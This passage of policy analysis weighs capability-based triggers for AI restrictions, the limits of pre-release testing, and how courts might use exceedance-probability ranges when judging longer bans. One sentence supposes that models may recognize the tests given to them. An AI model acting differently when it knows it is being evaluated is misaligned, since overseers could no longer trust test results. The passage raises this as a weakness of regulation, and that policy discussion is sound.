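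A capability trigger depends on abilities that developers can test for before release. But tests go out of date, and models may recognize them. Many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, a model that can find software flaws can help defenders as well as criminals. A capability trigger therefore makes most sense for steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as a report, further tests or a short pause.

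For a longer ban, the government should also have to explain how the ability could lead to a loss above the threshold and roughly how likely that is. An exceedance probability would be useful evidence at that stage if the agency published the whole range of estimates and the scenarios behind it. If the whole range was far above or below the legal limit, a court could rely on it with some confidence. If the range ran from 0.02% to 3% and the limit was 1%, the court would have to decide mainly on other evidence, such as what the model did in tests and whether its developer could shut it down in time.
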